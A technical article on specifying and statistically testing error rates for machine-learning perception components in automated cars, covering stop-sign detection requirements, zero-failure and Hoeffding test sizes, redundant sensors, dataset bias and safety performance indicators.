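| P(collision) | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| P(severe injury) | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| δ per approach | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |

Underestimates are allowed to be three times as large as overestimates and to exceed their limit a hundred times as often. If the engineers set the same limits for both, they would have to choose the stricter values, and the developers would spend much of their effort on errors that rarely hurt anyone.

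Separate limits also allow the software to reduce large overestimates by subtracting a fixed distance from every estimate. Suppose the errors follow a normal distribution around zero with a standard deviation of 0.5 m. An overestimate of more than 2 m is then four standard deviations from the average and occurs in about 3 × 10⁻⁵ of approaches, 60 times the permitted share. If the software subtracts 1 m from every estimate, the result is more than 2 m too high only when the original was more than 3 m too high, and the probability falls to about 10⁻⁹. Underestimates of more than 6 m remain extremely unlikely. This works only if large errors are as rare as the normal distribution predicts. A detector that occasionally mistakes a reflection for the car may be wrong by 20 m far more often than that, and subtracting 1 m hardly helps.

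The direction of an error matters for labels as well as distances. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, point out that reading a 40 mph speed sign as 30 mph is less serious than reading it as 70 mph. An accuracy score that counts both as wrong labels does not capture this difference.

### From an hourly failure rate to a share of errors

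Machinery engineers already have a formula for δ, based on IEC TS 62998-1, *Safety of machinery* (2019), a technical specification for sensors that protect people from machines. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (Morikawa and Matsubara, 2020) proposes using this formula for machine learning. Morikawa and Matsubara believe that the general safety standards do not permit software requirements with an explicit probability of failure. The sensor specification does set required probabilities, because a sensor's readings vary with its surroundings, and they argue that a trained model's outputs vary in a similar way.

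The formula is

P > 1 − L/D

P is the probability that the output is within the acceptable range. L is the highest permitted rate of dangerous failures per hour, and D is the demand rate, the number of times per hour that the system needs a correct output. If a share 1 − P of the demands fail, D × (1 − P) dangerous failures occur per hour, which must be less than L. The permitted share of errors is therefore δ = L/D. The acceptable range determines the permitted size of error, ε.

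The specification also has a table of required probabilities, in which Morikawa and Matsubara give 1 − 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ for SIL 3, the second-strictest safety integrity level. SIL 3 allows at most 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, so this value implies a demand rate of four per hour. That rate may suit a machine that people approach occasionally, but a car that approaches 80 stopped vehicles an hour would need δ = 1.25 × 10⁻⁹ to meet the same hourly limit. Developers who use AI in cars should therefore calculate L/D for their own system instead of copying the value from the table.

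They also have to decide what counts as a demand. A detector that processes ten images a second produces 36,000 outputs an hour. If each image counted as a demand, δ would have to be less than 3 × 10⁻¹², which is far stricter than necessary when the tracking software can keep following an object through several misses. The formula works only if each failed demand is a dangerous failure, so for most detectors a demand should be an encounter.

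Morikawa and Matsubara apply the method to a model that measures distance, and assume that its outputs follow a normal distribution. To meet the SIL 3 value, the acceptable range must extend about 5.6 standard deviations to either side of the true distance. If the machine can tolerate an error of 1 m, the standard deviation can be at most 18 cm. This result, like that of subtracting 1 m from every estimate, depends on errors so rare that the assumed distribution may not describe them.

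In a rough comparison of five ways to fit machine learning into the safety standards, Morikawa and Matsubara rate this method and evidence from long use as the least costly and least difficult overall. They caution that engineers have little experience with the method and that the specification is not widely known. That may change, because IEC is turning the specification into a full international standard. The draft, IEC's *Varnost strojev* (2026, Slovenian edition), keeps a table of minimum probabilities at high demand rates. National committees had until 1 May 2026 to vote on the draft.

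### The stop-sign requirements

Hawkins sets three requirements for a detector that has to recognise stop signs on the car's planned path:

| | Requirement | Permitted share of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Find the sign in its correct location when it is within 80 m | 5% of images |
| False alarms | Do not report a sign where there is none | Probably 1% of images |
| Position | Place the sign within 1.2 m of its true position | Not stated |

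A false alarm can cause a rear-end collision or prompt another driver to overtake suddenly. A sign's position matters because some signs apply only to certain lanes. A car that applies a motorway exit's sign to the main carriageway may brake abruptly.

The table includes the word "probably" because the second requirement is ambiguous. Where there is no sign, the detector "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame". This could mean that it must report nothing in more than 99% of such images, or that it must never report a non-existent sign with more than 99% confidence. Under the first reading, a camera that takes 30 images a second could produce about 1,080 false alarms an hour, so the decision software would have to filter out nearly all of them. Under the second, the detector could raise a false alarm in every image if its confidence stayed at 98%.

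The position requirement has a value for ε but none for δ. Read literally, it forbids even one sign placed 1.3 m from its true position, and no camera-based detector can be guaranteed to meet that requirement. A clearer version would combine the first and third requirements by requiring the detector to find the sign and place it within 1.2 m of its true position in at least 95% of images.

Hawkins does not say how many signs a car may miss per 1,000 miles, so his example does not show that 95% is safe enough.

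### What a pooled share can hide

The 95% is calculated over all images of all signs together. A detector would meet it exactly if it missed one sign in 20 in every image of that sign and detected the other 19 in every image. If a car with this detector encountered 200 stop signs in 1,000 miles, it would never detect ten of them.

The next table compares four hypothetical detectors that all miss 5% of images. Each approach provides 100 images, and 5% of approaches happen in fog.

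| Detector | Signs never detected | Longest run of misses | Images missed in fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses every 20th image | None | 1 | 5% |
| Misses the first five images of each approach | None | 5 | 5% |
| Never sees one sign in 20, in any weather | 5% | 100 | 5% |
| Never sees a sign in fog | 5% | 100 | 100% |

The first two detectors are probably harmless, since the second misses signs only when they are still far away. The other two would make the car drive past stop signs. The pooled share does not distinguish among the four.

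Pooling also gives more weight to slow approaches. At 50 km/h, a car covers 80 m in just under six seconds and takes about 170 images at 30 per second. If it queues for a minute in front of the sign, it takes another 1,800, about as many as ten ordinary approaches. Most of these extra images are nearly identical and show the sign at close range. A detector's score can therefore rise in heavy traffic even if the detector is no better at finding signs in time.

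### Limits for encounters, conditions and runs of misses

The most direct remedy is to set a limit per encounter. For stop signs, engineers could require that, in all but a share δ of approaches, the detector finds the sign often enough before the last point at which the car can stop comfortably. The rule of six detections in twelve images for aircraft is a limit of this kind. A limit per encounter matches how engineers calculate the risk budget, and a long queue in front of one sign still counts as one encounter. But developers need to test many different signs, because more images of the same sign add little.

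Engineers can also limit errors over short sequences. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents the safety case for an emergency braking system that uses radar and a camera to detect pedestrians in simulation. Within 50 m, the recognition component may miss at most 7% of pedestrians. In 99% of sequences of five consecutive images, it may miss each pedestrian within 80 m in at most one image. At ten images a second, each sequence lasts half a second.

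The second limit is stricter if misses are independent. A detector that missed 7% of images at random would miss a pedestrian at least twice in

1 − 0.93⁵ − 5 × 0.07 × 0.93⁴ ≈ 4.2%

of sequences, more than four times the permitted 1%. To meet the limit, it could miss only about 3.3% of images. However, the sequence limit is itself a pooled share. A detector that never recognised one pedestrian in 100 could meet it as long as it recognised everyone else and each pedestrian appeared in equally many sequences. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* therefore improves on a limit per image without fully solving the problem.

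A limit on consecutive misses is useful when the vehicle's tracking software can bridge a known number of them. For the nine-miss tracker described by Salay and colleagues, the limit would be eight. Used alone, this limit would be far too lenient, because a detector could meet it by finding the car in only one image out of nine. For most of the approach, the tracker would then rely on a position up to 0.8 seconds old. At 40 km/h, the vehicle travels about 9 m in that time. Engineers therefore need to combine this limit with one on the overall share of misses.

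Setting limits for separate conditions, or subdomains, reveals weaknesses, such as a detector failing in fog. Hawkins requires his detector to maintain performance across four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three levels each of ambient light, obstruction and damage to the sign. His selected model performs above the required level until simulated haze reaches 0.5 on the test scale. Engineers could use such a result to decide when the car should stop relying on the detector.

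These conditions have 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. Hawkins's dataset contains about 52,000 images of 43 types of sign, or about 1,200 images per type. Even if spread evenly, that is less than one image of each type per combination. Some combinations cannot occur, and he fills some gaps with artificially altered images, but developers can realistically set statistical limits only for single conditions and a few important combinations.

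Engineers can make all the subdomain limits equal or let them vary. If they vary, the weighted average has to stay within the overall limit:

Σ wⱼ δⱼ ≤ δ

Here wⱼ is the share of encounters in condition j, and δⱼ is the permitted share of failures in it. Suppose the overall limit is 10⁻⁴ and 2% of approaches are in fog. If the detector may fail in 10⁻³ of the foggy approaches, those failures account for 2 × 10⁻⁵ of the overall 10⁻⁴, and the detector may fail in about 8.2 × 10⁻⁵ of the other approaches. Salay and colleagues suggest taking the weights wⱼ from sources such as weather services and, for the colours and shapes of cars, sales statistics.

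Limits that vary by condition are easier to achieve, but they depend on the assumed share of each condition. If the same car is sold in a region where fog makes up 20% of approaches, its failure rate rises to about 2.7 × 10⁻⁴, even though the detector meets both subdomain limits. If the detector meets 10⁻⁴ in every condition, the overall limit holds for any mix of conditions. This protection is worth the extra difficulty for cars that people can drive anywhere, unless the car can reliably switch the function off in fog.

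Salay and colleagues also note that different conditions may need different calculations. When rain disturbs one position measurement, the next may be unaffected, but when the surface of an oncoming car reflects poorly, the error will probably recur in every image. The same limit on errors per image can therefore be safe in rain and unsafe for such a car.

*CUBICS* (2026) extends safety contracts by defining a separate contract for each operating situation and combining these into a guarantee for the whole operating domain. The guarantees are beliefs based on the available evidence rather than fixed pass marks. One component's guarantee can serve as evidence for the next component's assumptions, so a planner's contract can build on what the perception system guarantees in the current situation. This avoids the need for a single statistical model of the entire vehicle, but engineers still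 have to choose the situations, and a weakness that affects only part of a situation can remain hidden.

None of these limits replaces the others. In the table of four detectors, a limit for fog would not catch the third, because the signs it misses occur in all weather. A limit per encounter would catch both dangerous detectors but would not show that fog caused the fourth one's failures.

### One score for three requirements

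Hawkins replaces the three stop-sign requirements with a single target for the trained model, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. To calculate average precision, developers vary how confident the model must be to report a sign. At each setting, they measure recall (the share of real signs it finds) and precision (the share of its detections that are correct). Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall. The "mean" is usually an average over several types of object.

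A detection counts as correct only if its box in the image overlaps enough with the true box. The score therefore reflects position errors as well as misses and false alarms, which is why Hawkins chose it. He considers 0.90 an acceptable trade-off between these errors and says that developers must justify the value.

But a minimum average precision cannot guarantee three separate limits, because it lets one kind of error offset another. A detector that finds 90% of signs and never raises a false alarm has an average precision of 0.90, so it passes even though it misses 10% of signs instead of the permitted 5%. A detector that finds every sign but has a precision of 90% at every setting also scores 0.90. For every 100 real signs, it would report about 11 that do not exist. If the test set contained 100 real signs and 100 empty images, and each false alarm occurred in a different empty image,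 the detector would raise a false alarm in about 11% of empty images instead of the permitted 1%.

The score also changes with the mixture of test images. Suppose a detector finds every sign and raises a false alarm in 1% of empty images. If half of the images contain a sign, its precision is 99%. If only one in 100 does, as might happen on a real road, its precision is about 50%, and its average precision is probably much lower too, even though its error rates are the same.

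Position is the hardest requirement to translate. Developers measure the overlap between two boxes by dividing the area the boxes share by the total area they cover, and a common threshold for a correct detection is 50%. Suppose the car estimates a sign's distance from the size of its box, and the detected box is correctly centred but too small. At an overlap of 50%, a sign 80 m away would appear to be 113 m away. Keeping the error within 1.2 m at that distance requires an overlap of about 97%, while 80% is enough at 10 m, so no single threshold corresponds to 1.2 m throughout the approach. A car that measures distance with lidar or looks up signs on a map avoids this problem, but the overlap is then an even poorer guide to the final position error.

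Hawkins acknowledges that overlap is not a distance, and asks developers to show that any overlap too small to count as a detection in the score also means a position error of more than 1.2 m. This could show that the score is not unnecessarily strict, but safety depends on the converse, that every position error of more than 1.2 m counts as a failed detection. Even showing the converse would not be enough, because an average of 0.90 allows some failed detections.

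Hawkins and colleagues warn in their 2021 guidance that relying too much on one measure can produce systems that meet their acceptance criteria but behave in unintended ways. Their example sets two separate requirements for a pedestrian detector: an accuracy of at least 0.93 in recognising that a person is present, and a position error of at most 5 pixels. The pixel limit must still be converted to metres, because a pixel covers eight times as much width at 80 m as at 10 m.

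Mean average precision remains useful for comparing models during training. For the safety requirement, developers should report misses, false alarms and position errors separately, at the confidence setting the car will use.

### Keeping the deviation continuous

Any limit with a fixed ε treats an error just above ε the same as a much larger one. Werling and colleagues avoid this in BMW's calculations by using safety performance variables. These are random variables that describe how far part of the system may deviate from its specified behaviour.

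For the partially blocked lane, the main uncertainties are when each sensor detects the obstacle and how accurately it estimates the obstacle's position and speed. BMW's engineers combine these into one variable per sensor, the distance at which its estimates of position and speed come within defined limits. Once they do, the simulation always assumes the largest error those limits allow. The limits are therefore fixed, like ε, but the detection distance can take any value. Another variable is the brake delay.

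With a pass/fail limit, every detection below the required distance would count as a total failure of that sensor, so Werling and colleagues would overestimate the risk.

To illustrate the size of the effect, suppose the requirement is detection at 20 m and the car brakes at 8 m/s² without delay.

| Detection distance | Pass or fail | Impact speed from 60 km/h | Impact speed from 30 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
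| 20 m | Pass | No collision | No collision |
| 15 m | Fail | 22 km/h | No collision |
| 10 m | Fail | 39 km/h | No collision |
| 3 m | Fail | 55 km/h | 17 km/h |
| Never | Fail | 60 km/h | 30 km/h |

A pass/fail count would treat the last four rows alike. If most failures were detections at 15 m, assuming a full-speed impact for each one would greatly overestimate the number of severe injuries. The engineers might then spend months making slightly late detections earlier, even though complete misses caused nearly all of the risk.

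To achieve this accuracy, engineers need the whole distribution of detection distances, including how it changes with speed and weather, and a simulation that estimates injuries from it. A manufacturer who controls the whole vehicle can obtain all this, but a supplier who sells only the detector needs a target they can check without the rest of the car.

A possible compromise is to set several pairs of ε and δ. For example, the detector might have to find the obstacle at 20 m in all but one encounter in 1,000, at 15 m in all but one in 100,000, and at 10 m in all but one in a million. The supplier still has fixed limits to test against, and the vehicle manufacturer can calculate an upper limit on the risk by assuming the worst case within each step.

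## Testing whether an error rate is low enough

A limit such as one failure in two million encounters applies to the true failure rate, the share of encounters the component would fail if it were used endlessly in its operating domain. Tests give only an observed rate from a finite number of trials, which can differ from the true rate by chance. For example, Pai limits the true miss rate of the network that detects "No Entry" signs to 12.4% per image and its observed rate in tests to 10%. A network with a true miss rate of 15% would still have about a one-in-ten chance of passing a test on 100 independent images by missing ten or fewer signs.

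Burton points out that a lower target error rate requires a more precise estimate. An uncertainty of one percentage point may be acceptable when the target is 10%, but it is 50 times as large as a target of 2 × 10⁻⁴.

### The zero-failure rule

Suppose that a component fails each encounter with probability p, and that the encounters are independent. The probability that it gets through n encounters without a failure is

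(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn).

The tester wants a component that only just reaches the limit to have at most a 5% chance of passing by luck. Setting e^(−pn) = 0.05 gives pn = ln 20 ≈ 3, so

n ≈ 3/p.

If about 3/p independent encounters produce no failure, the tester can state with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below p. This means that a component with a failure rate of p or higher would pass such a test at most one time in twenty, not that the component has a 95% probability of being safe.

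For Pai's limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ per sign, the rule requires about 15,000 signs, or 7,500 flights with two signs each. For BMW's limit of 5 × 10⁻⁷ for a partially blocked lane, it requires about 6 million encounters, or 300 million hours of driving at one encounter every 50 hours. A fleet of 250,000 cars, each driving itself for 400 hours a year, would take three years, but the manufacturer needs the result before selling the cars. Werling and colleagues call this the "Approval Trap".

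If failures occur, the test has to be longer:

| Failures in the test | Encounters needed | For 2 × 10⁻⁴ | For 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/p | 15,000 | 6.0 million |
| 1 | 4.7/p | 23,700 | 9.5 million |
| 2 | 6.3/p | 31,500 | 12.6 million |

The tester should choose a row before starting, because extending the test after each failure until the results fit some row gives a bad component several chances to pass.

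A component can also fail the test when its true error rate is below the limit. If the rate is half the limit, the component has only a 22% chance of completing 15,000 encounters without a failure. At a tenth of the limit, the chance is 74%. Developers therefore need either a component with an error rate far below the limit or enough time for a longer test that allows a few failures.

### Why BMW's figure is 2 million

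Werling and colleagues estimate that the blocked lane would take about 2 million successful trials, a third of the number above. The difference comes from the standard of evidence. When they add one failure and two encounters to a sensor's count, they are calculating a Bayesian average, which starts by treating every failure probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely and then updates this with the test results. After f failures in n encounters, the average is

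(f + 1)/(n + 2).

With no failures in 2 million encounters, this average is almost exactly 5 × 10⁻⁷. But an average can meet the limit even when there is a substantial probability that the true rate exceeds it. Under the same starting assumption, that probability is still 37%, and reducing it to 5% again takes about 6 million encounters.

BMW's engineers use the average to predict how many injuries to expect, and it is the right quantity for that. It protects less against being wrong about a particular product. All the cars run the same software, so if its failure rate is too high, the whole fleet is affected. An authority that wants assurance about that product has good reason to ask for the 95% bound.

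The average and the 95% bound differ in the same way when the failure rate is measured per hour. In another example from Werling and colleagues, a lane-estimation system runs for 2,000 hours without a failure. Their average is one failure in 2,000 hours, and the 95% bound is three in 2,000, or about one in 670.

### Hoeffding's inequality

A test without failures is unrealistic for Pai's network, which may miss one image in ten. The tester instead needs to know how far the observed rate could be from the true one. For n independent samples, Hoeffding's inequality gives a limit:

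P(|true rate − observed rate| > t) ≤ 2e^(−2nt²)

Here t is the tolerance. If α is the largest acceptable probability of exceeding it, the number of samples must be at least

n = ln(2/α) / (2t²).

Pai sets the tolerance at 0.012, half the gap between the 10% allowed in tests and the 12.4% that the component can bear, and α at 0.001. The result is

ln(2,000) / (2 × 0.012²) ≈ 26,393 images.

This number is pessimistic because the inequality holds for every distribution of results, including the least favourable. For a yes-or-no outcome, results vary most when the true rate is 50%, and much less when it is near 10%. Pai mentions the normal approximation as a less demanding alternative. With a miss rate of 10% and the same tolerance, it gives about 6,800 images.

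The inequality is a poor choice for very low limits, because halving the tolerance quadruples the number of samples required. Showing with 95% confidence that an observed rate is within 2 × 10⁻⁴ of the true one takes about 46 million samples. The zero-failure rule needs only 15,000 for a limit of that size, because it uses the fact that no failure occurred.

### Testing redundant sensors separately

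The blocked lane becomes testable when engineers measure each sensor and calculate the failure rate of the vote. Each of three independent sensors may then fail once in about 2,450 encounters, and showing this takes far less testing:

| Standard of evidence | Whole system tested directly | Each sensor tested |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian average | 2 million encounters | 2,450 encounters |
| 95% confidence | 6 million encounters | 10,000 encounters |

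All four numbers apply to tests without failures. The last one is more than three times 2,450 because the bounds for all three sensors must hold at once. The sensors can share the same encounters, so the engineers need 10,000 in total.

The saving depends on the sensors failing independently, and the test provides very little evidence that they do. If no two sensors fail together in 10,000 encounters, the zero-failure rule shows only that the joint failure rate is below 3 × 10⁻⁴, and that bound is 600 times the limit. The rest of the claim depends on the argument that the sensors fail for different reasons.

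Engineers can strengthen the argument by testing in the specific situation it covers. Radar and lidar may both have trouble with stationary objects, so their failures would be correlated in a test that mixed moving and stationary vehicles. Werling and colleagues estimate each sensor's performance for stationary vehicles only, so the failure rate measured for each sensor already includes the effect of this shared weakness.

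Late detections also provide evidence, and they are far more common than complete failures. Every successful encounter gives a detection distance for each sensor. In one example, known factors such as speed and the obstacle's position explain about half of the variation in a sensor's detection distance (on a logarithmic scale). If the unexplained variation is correlated between two sensors, the engineers have probably overlooked a common cause. Even without such a correlation, both sensors could still fail completely for the same reason.

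### Images from the same video

All these formulas count independent samples, and consecutive images from one video are not independent. At twelve images per sign, Pai's 26,393 images could come from only 2,200 signs. A standard correction from survey statistics divides the number of images by

1 + (m − 1)r,

where m is the number of images per sign and r is the correlation between errors on images of the same sign. With r = 0.5, the 26,393 images are worth about 4,100 independent ones. If the network always gets either all twelve right or all twelve wrong, they are worth 2,200.

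Counting signs instead of images removes most of the problem, but 15,000 approaches to the same 50 signs would still provide little evidence about other signs. Developers also have to keep each video entirely in either the training data or the test data. Otherwise they test the network on images almost identical to those it learned from.

The results of neighbouring staged tests can also be related, for example if the light changes slowly over the day. Werling and colleagues check for this by plotting the unexplained part of their measurements in the order of the tests and looking for a drift or pattern.

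### Test data that do not match use

A simple count of failures gives every test input the same weight, so Burton recommends choosing test inputs that reflect the expected conditions.

Suppose a detector fails in 20% of foggy encounters and 0.1% of others. If fog makes up 5% of encounters in use but only 1% in the test, the expected failure rate in the test is 0.3%, while the rate in use is 1.1%. Ten times as much test data with the same share of fog would make the tester more confident in the wrong rate.

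Data can also stop being representative because developers have seen them. BMW records its track tests so that engineers can run each new software version on the old sensor data without driving again. But if the engineers keep correcting the failures they find in these recordings, the software will eventually do better on them than on the road. Werling and colleagues recommend keeping separate data for the final validation and restricting the development team's access to them.

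### Rare conditions

A large test can contain very few examples of the conditions that matter most. If 2% of encounters are in fog, a test with 15,000 encounters includes about 300 foggy ones. Even with no failures, these support only the claim that the failure rate in fog is below 1%. To show that it is below 2 × 10⁻⁴, a tester who sampled at random would need 750,000 encounters. Seeking out fog deliberately, then weighting the results by how often fog occurs, takes much less testing.

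*CUBICS* reports a detector that found 65.3% of 24,650 people in a public set of driving images. In clear daylight it found 65.0%, close to the overall rate, but in fog at dawn or dusk it found only 5 out of 22. With so few people, the true share in those foggy conditions could be anywhere between about 10% and 44%. This suggests that the detector is worse in fog, but the sample is too small to show how much worse.

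Some conditions matter only in combination. Werling and colleagues illustrate this with simulated measurements of how four factors affect a sensor's detection distance. In their formula, the angle of the blocking vehicle matters only when the approaching car is fast. Changing one factor at a time while keeping the others at their low values doesn't reveal this effect, even with 100 tests, because the angle varies only at low speed. Testing all 16 combinations of high and low values reveals it with 96 tests. With many more factors, testing every combination becomes impractical, so engineers have to select combinations based on what they know about the sensor.

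### Labelling errors

To count a miss, testers have to know what was there. They usually rely on people to label the recordings, and people make mistakes too. If one label in 1,000 is wrong, a test with 15,000 encounters contains about 15 wrong labels. A detector at the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ would fail only about three times, so most of the apparent failures could be labelling errors.

Rechecking every apparent failure takes little work because there are so few, but it finds only the labelling errors that make the detector look worse than it is. If a labeller and the detector both overlook a sign behind a branch, they don't disagree, so nobody checks. Suppose a detector misses one sign in 1,000, and the labellers overlook 90% of those missed signs because they are hard to see. The observed miss rate is then about 1 × 10⁻⁴, half the limit, although the true rate is five times the limit.

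Independent measurements reduce this risk. On a test track, staff know where they placed the obstacle. On public roads, labellers can use a map of signs or look at images taken from closer up, where the sign is easier to see.

### Whether image datasets can ever be large enough

In *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*, Goldman and Tsotsos (2024) argue that more images will not solve the problem. Their claim applies only when someone must show that a failure rate is below a threshold, such as to meet a safety requirement for a detector.

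Goldman and Tsotsos point out that a camera could take at least 10⁴⁰⁰ different pictures of 1,200 by 1,200 pixels, so even a billion images are a vanishingly small share. This would not matter if the images were sampled at random. The zero-failure rule doesn't depend on the size of the population, so 15,000 random encounters are just as informative whether they come from a million possibilities or from 10⁴⁰⁰. Goldman and Tsotsos accept that random samples give accurate results, but they object that people choose images because they are easy to obtain, and that such images may also be easier to recognise. As evidence, they cite studies in which image classifiers did much worse on images from other datasets.

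For a sample that is not random, they give the expected squared error of the measured accuracy as

ρ² × (N − 1)/n × (1 − n/N) × σ².

N is the number of possible images, n is the number tested, and σ² is the variance of the model's accuracy across images, which is at most ¼. ρ is the correlation between whether an image is selected and whether the model gets it right. (Strictly, the formula uses the expected value of ρ².) Goldman and Tsotsos assume a correlation of about 0.1, which social scientists would consider small. If the dataset then contained half of all possible images, the accuracy estimate would still typically be off by up to 5 percentage points, as with a random sample of 100. If 10²⁰ images were possible, half would be 5 × 10¹⁹, far more than anyone could collect.

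This last step is weak because it keeps the correlation at 0.1 for every size of dataset. The same paper gives an upper limit on the correlation, which is about 10⁻⁷ for a sample of one million images out of 10²⁰. The requirement to test half of all images therefore does not apply to real datasets. The underlying concern is still justified, because a correlation of 10⁻⁸ in that sample would produce the same error of 5 percentage points, and nobody can determine the correlation from the dataset alone.

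A better reply is to make the sample random, or nearly so. Goldman and Tsotsos suggest testing on every X-ray image that one hospital takes in a year, which works for that hospital if its images change little from year to year. A car manufacturer could record randomly chosen moments from its customers' cars. This would give a fair sample of how those customers drive, but not necessarily of how people will use a new system in another country.

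Recording at random would capture too few blocked lanes, so BMW's engineers use fleet data only to learn how often each speed, angle and position occurs. In Werling and colleagues' example, the engineers then stage 1,000 encounters on a test track, drawing the conditions at random from these distributions. Convenience no longer determines which speeds and angles they test, though it may still affect anything they left out of the model, such as the paintwork of the vehicle they use as an obstacle.

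Weighting known groups, such as foggy images, also helps, but it cannot correct biased sampling within a group. For example, all the foggy images in a dataset might show light fog because people stay at home in thick fog.

Goldman and Tsotsos recommend assessing how a model reaches its decisions instead of relying on accuracy. This could reveal that a ship detector responds to water rather than to ships. It would not produce an error rate to compare with a risk budget, so it can supplement statistical testing but not replace it. Their argument is a strong reason to distrust error rates measured on conveniently available images, but it doesn't prove that testing is impossible.

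### Adding doubts about the evidence

The confidence bounds above cover only the uncertainty that comes from a limited number of trials. Subjective logic, a method for calculating with uncertain beliefs, can also include doubts about the quality of the evidence. It divides a judgement into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. For r successes and s failures, they are usually

belief = r/(r + s + 2)

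disbelief = s/(r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2/(r + s + 2).

Without any data, the uncertainty is 1. The expected success rate is the belief plus half the uncertainty, which equals BMW's Bayesian average.

*Can you trust your ML metrics?* (Herd and Burton, 2024) applies the method to a network that recognises traffic signs. The car has to hand control back to the driver at construction sites, so missing a construction sign could be dangerous. The network recognised 470 of 480 such signs, or 98%. This gives a belief of 0.975, a disbelief of 0.021 and an uncertainty of 0.004.

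They then measure calibration, which is how well the network's stated confidence matches the actual outcomes. They use the Brier score, the average squared difference between the two, where 0 is perfect. The network's score is 0.004, from which they derive a belief of 0.995 that it is well calibrated. To account for the doubt about calibration, they multiply the belief and disbelief about the 98% by 0.995 and add the amount this removes to the uncertainty.

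| Evidence included | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Cautious estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of signs | 0.975 | 0.021 | 0.004 | 96% |
| Number of signs and calibration | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 95% |

The cautious estimates are the lower ends of 95% intervals and come from *Metrics as an indicator of AI safety*, an article by Fraunhofer IKS, the research institute where Herd and Burton did this work. Herd and Burton's paper gives slightly lower values because the intervals it labels as 95% are closer to 99%. Including calibration has about the same effect as reducing the test from 480 signs to about 200.

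Finally, Herd and Burton include coverage, the share of relevant combinations of conditions that appear in the data. They try different values for coverage instead of measuring it. Their cautious estimate falls to 91% if coverage is 99%, and to 70% if coverage is 90%.

These results depend heavily on the rule for combining the evidence. Coverage of 90% does not mean the measured score has a 90% chance of being valid, because the missing combinations may be very rare or no harder than the others. Herd and Burton acknowledge that further research is needed to show how well the resulting intervals capture the real statistical uncertainty.

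The method is also hard to use with strict limits. Because half of the uncertainty counts as failure, an uncertainty of 1% adds 0.5% to the expected failure rate. That is 25 times Pai's limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴, even if the component never fails a test. Changing the starting assumption would reduce this effect, but developers would have to justify the new one.

Subjective logic is more useful for deciding where to test next. *CUBICS* applies it separately to each combination of weather and lighting, and can later add data from operation. The test images contained only one truck on a foggy night, and the detector missed it. An ordinary score for this condition would be 0%, while subjective logic gives an expected success rate of 33% with an uncertainty of 67%. The high uncertainty means that engineers need more test images from foggy nights before they can judge the detector in that condition.

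## Safety performance indicators during operation

Tests before release cover only the conditions the testers thought of. Werling and colleagues give three reasons to keep measuring safety once customers use an automated car. Engineers may have overlooked a hazard, their assumptions may not match real roads, and traffic may change over time, possibly because of the automated cars. UN rules for automated lane keeping already require manufacturers to monitor their cars in use. Safety performance indicators (SPIs) link these measurements to the safety case.

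### Metric, threshold, evidence and claim

UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products from the American organisation Underwriters Laboratories, defines an SPI as "a metric supported by evidence that uses a threshold comparison" to condition a claim in the safety case. To condition a claim means to support or refute it. Koopman and Kane (2021), in *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)*, explain each part of the definition. Applied to stop signs, the parts could look like this:

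| Part | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Metric | A quantity that describes the product or the work on it | Number of stop signs missed |
| Threshold | A value that turns the metric into a yes or no | Fewer than five misses in 5,000 encounters |
| Evidence | Measurements, not theoretical calculations | Recordings from customers' cars |
| Claim | The statement in the safety case that is at stake | The car misses at most one stop sign in 5,000 |

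An SPI needs both a threshold and a claim in the safety case that depends on it. If a camera misses 1% of objects, nobody can tell from this figure alone whether the car is safe, because that also depends on the other sensors and on where the car drives. Koopman and Kane give the example of how smoothly a car takes corners. Passengers care about this, and jerky steering may be correlated with more crashes, but smoothness is an ordinary key performance indicator (KPI) if no claim in the safety case depends on it.

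ISO/PAS 8800 uses "KPI" differently. Its KPIs include the target metrics that an AI component must meet. Such a target can also serve as an SPI if engineers tie it to a claim and compare it with measurements. Under UL 4600, these measurements can come from development as well as operation.

The term "safety performance indicator" (SPI) is older than self-driving cars. The OECD's *Guidance on Developing Safety Performance Indicators For Industry* describes a seven-step programme for companies such as chemical manufacturers, and the EU's Seveso III Directive on major industrial accidents mentions SPIs as an option, according to the Joint Research Centre's *Safety Performance Indicators*.

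Some SPIs are lagging indicators, which count harm that has already happened, such as collisions. Leading indicators are meant to give a warning before anyone is hurt. Koopman (2020), in *Safety Performance Indicator (SPI) metrics (Metrics Episode 14)*, lists several, including near misses, objects whose classification flickers between two types, and how often the car has to use its emergency functions.

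Leading indicators matter most where redundancy hides a problem. In one of Koopman's examples, a car has two computers, and the safety calculation is based on each failing once a year. If one fails every ten minutes instead, the passengers may not notice all day, because the other takes over. But the faulty computer is failing about 50,000 times as often as assumed, so both will fail together much sooner than expected. Similarly, an emergency function that works 90% of the time instead of the assumed 99% leaves ten times as many dangerous situations unresolved.

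### The argument for using SPIs

In *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), several of whom work for the Volkswagen group, explain why SPIs should keep a safety case valid. Their main claim, which they divide into three parts, is that the manufacturer uses SPIs to maintain the safety case throughout the product's life.

First, the manufacturer has to define enough SPIs. Lagging indicators should cover every kind of accident and near miss, and leading indicators should give the manufacturer time to react. Important lower-level claims in the safety case, such as a claim about one sensor's miss rate, also need SPIs. Engineers have to update the SPIs when the system or its surroundings change.

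Second, the manufacturer has to collect violations reliably and find their causes in time. The time available depends on the size of the fleet. If a fault causes one collision per million kilometres and each car drives 100 km a day, a fleet of 1,000 cars has one collision every ten days, and a fleet of 100,000 has ten a day.

Third, the manufacturer has to respond by correcting the safety case, restricting how people can use the cars, or changing the system, for example with new training data.

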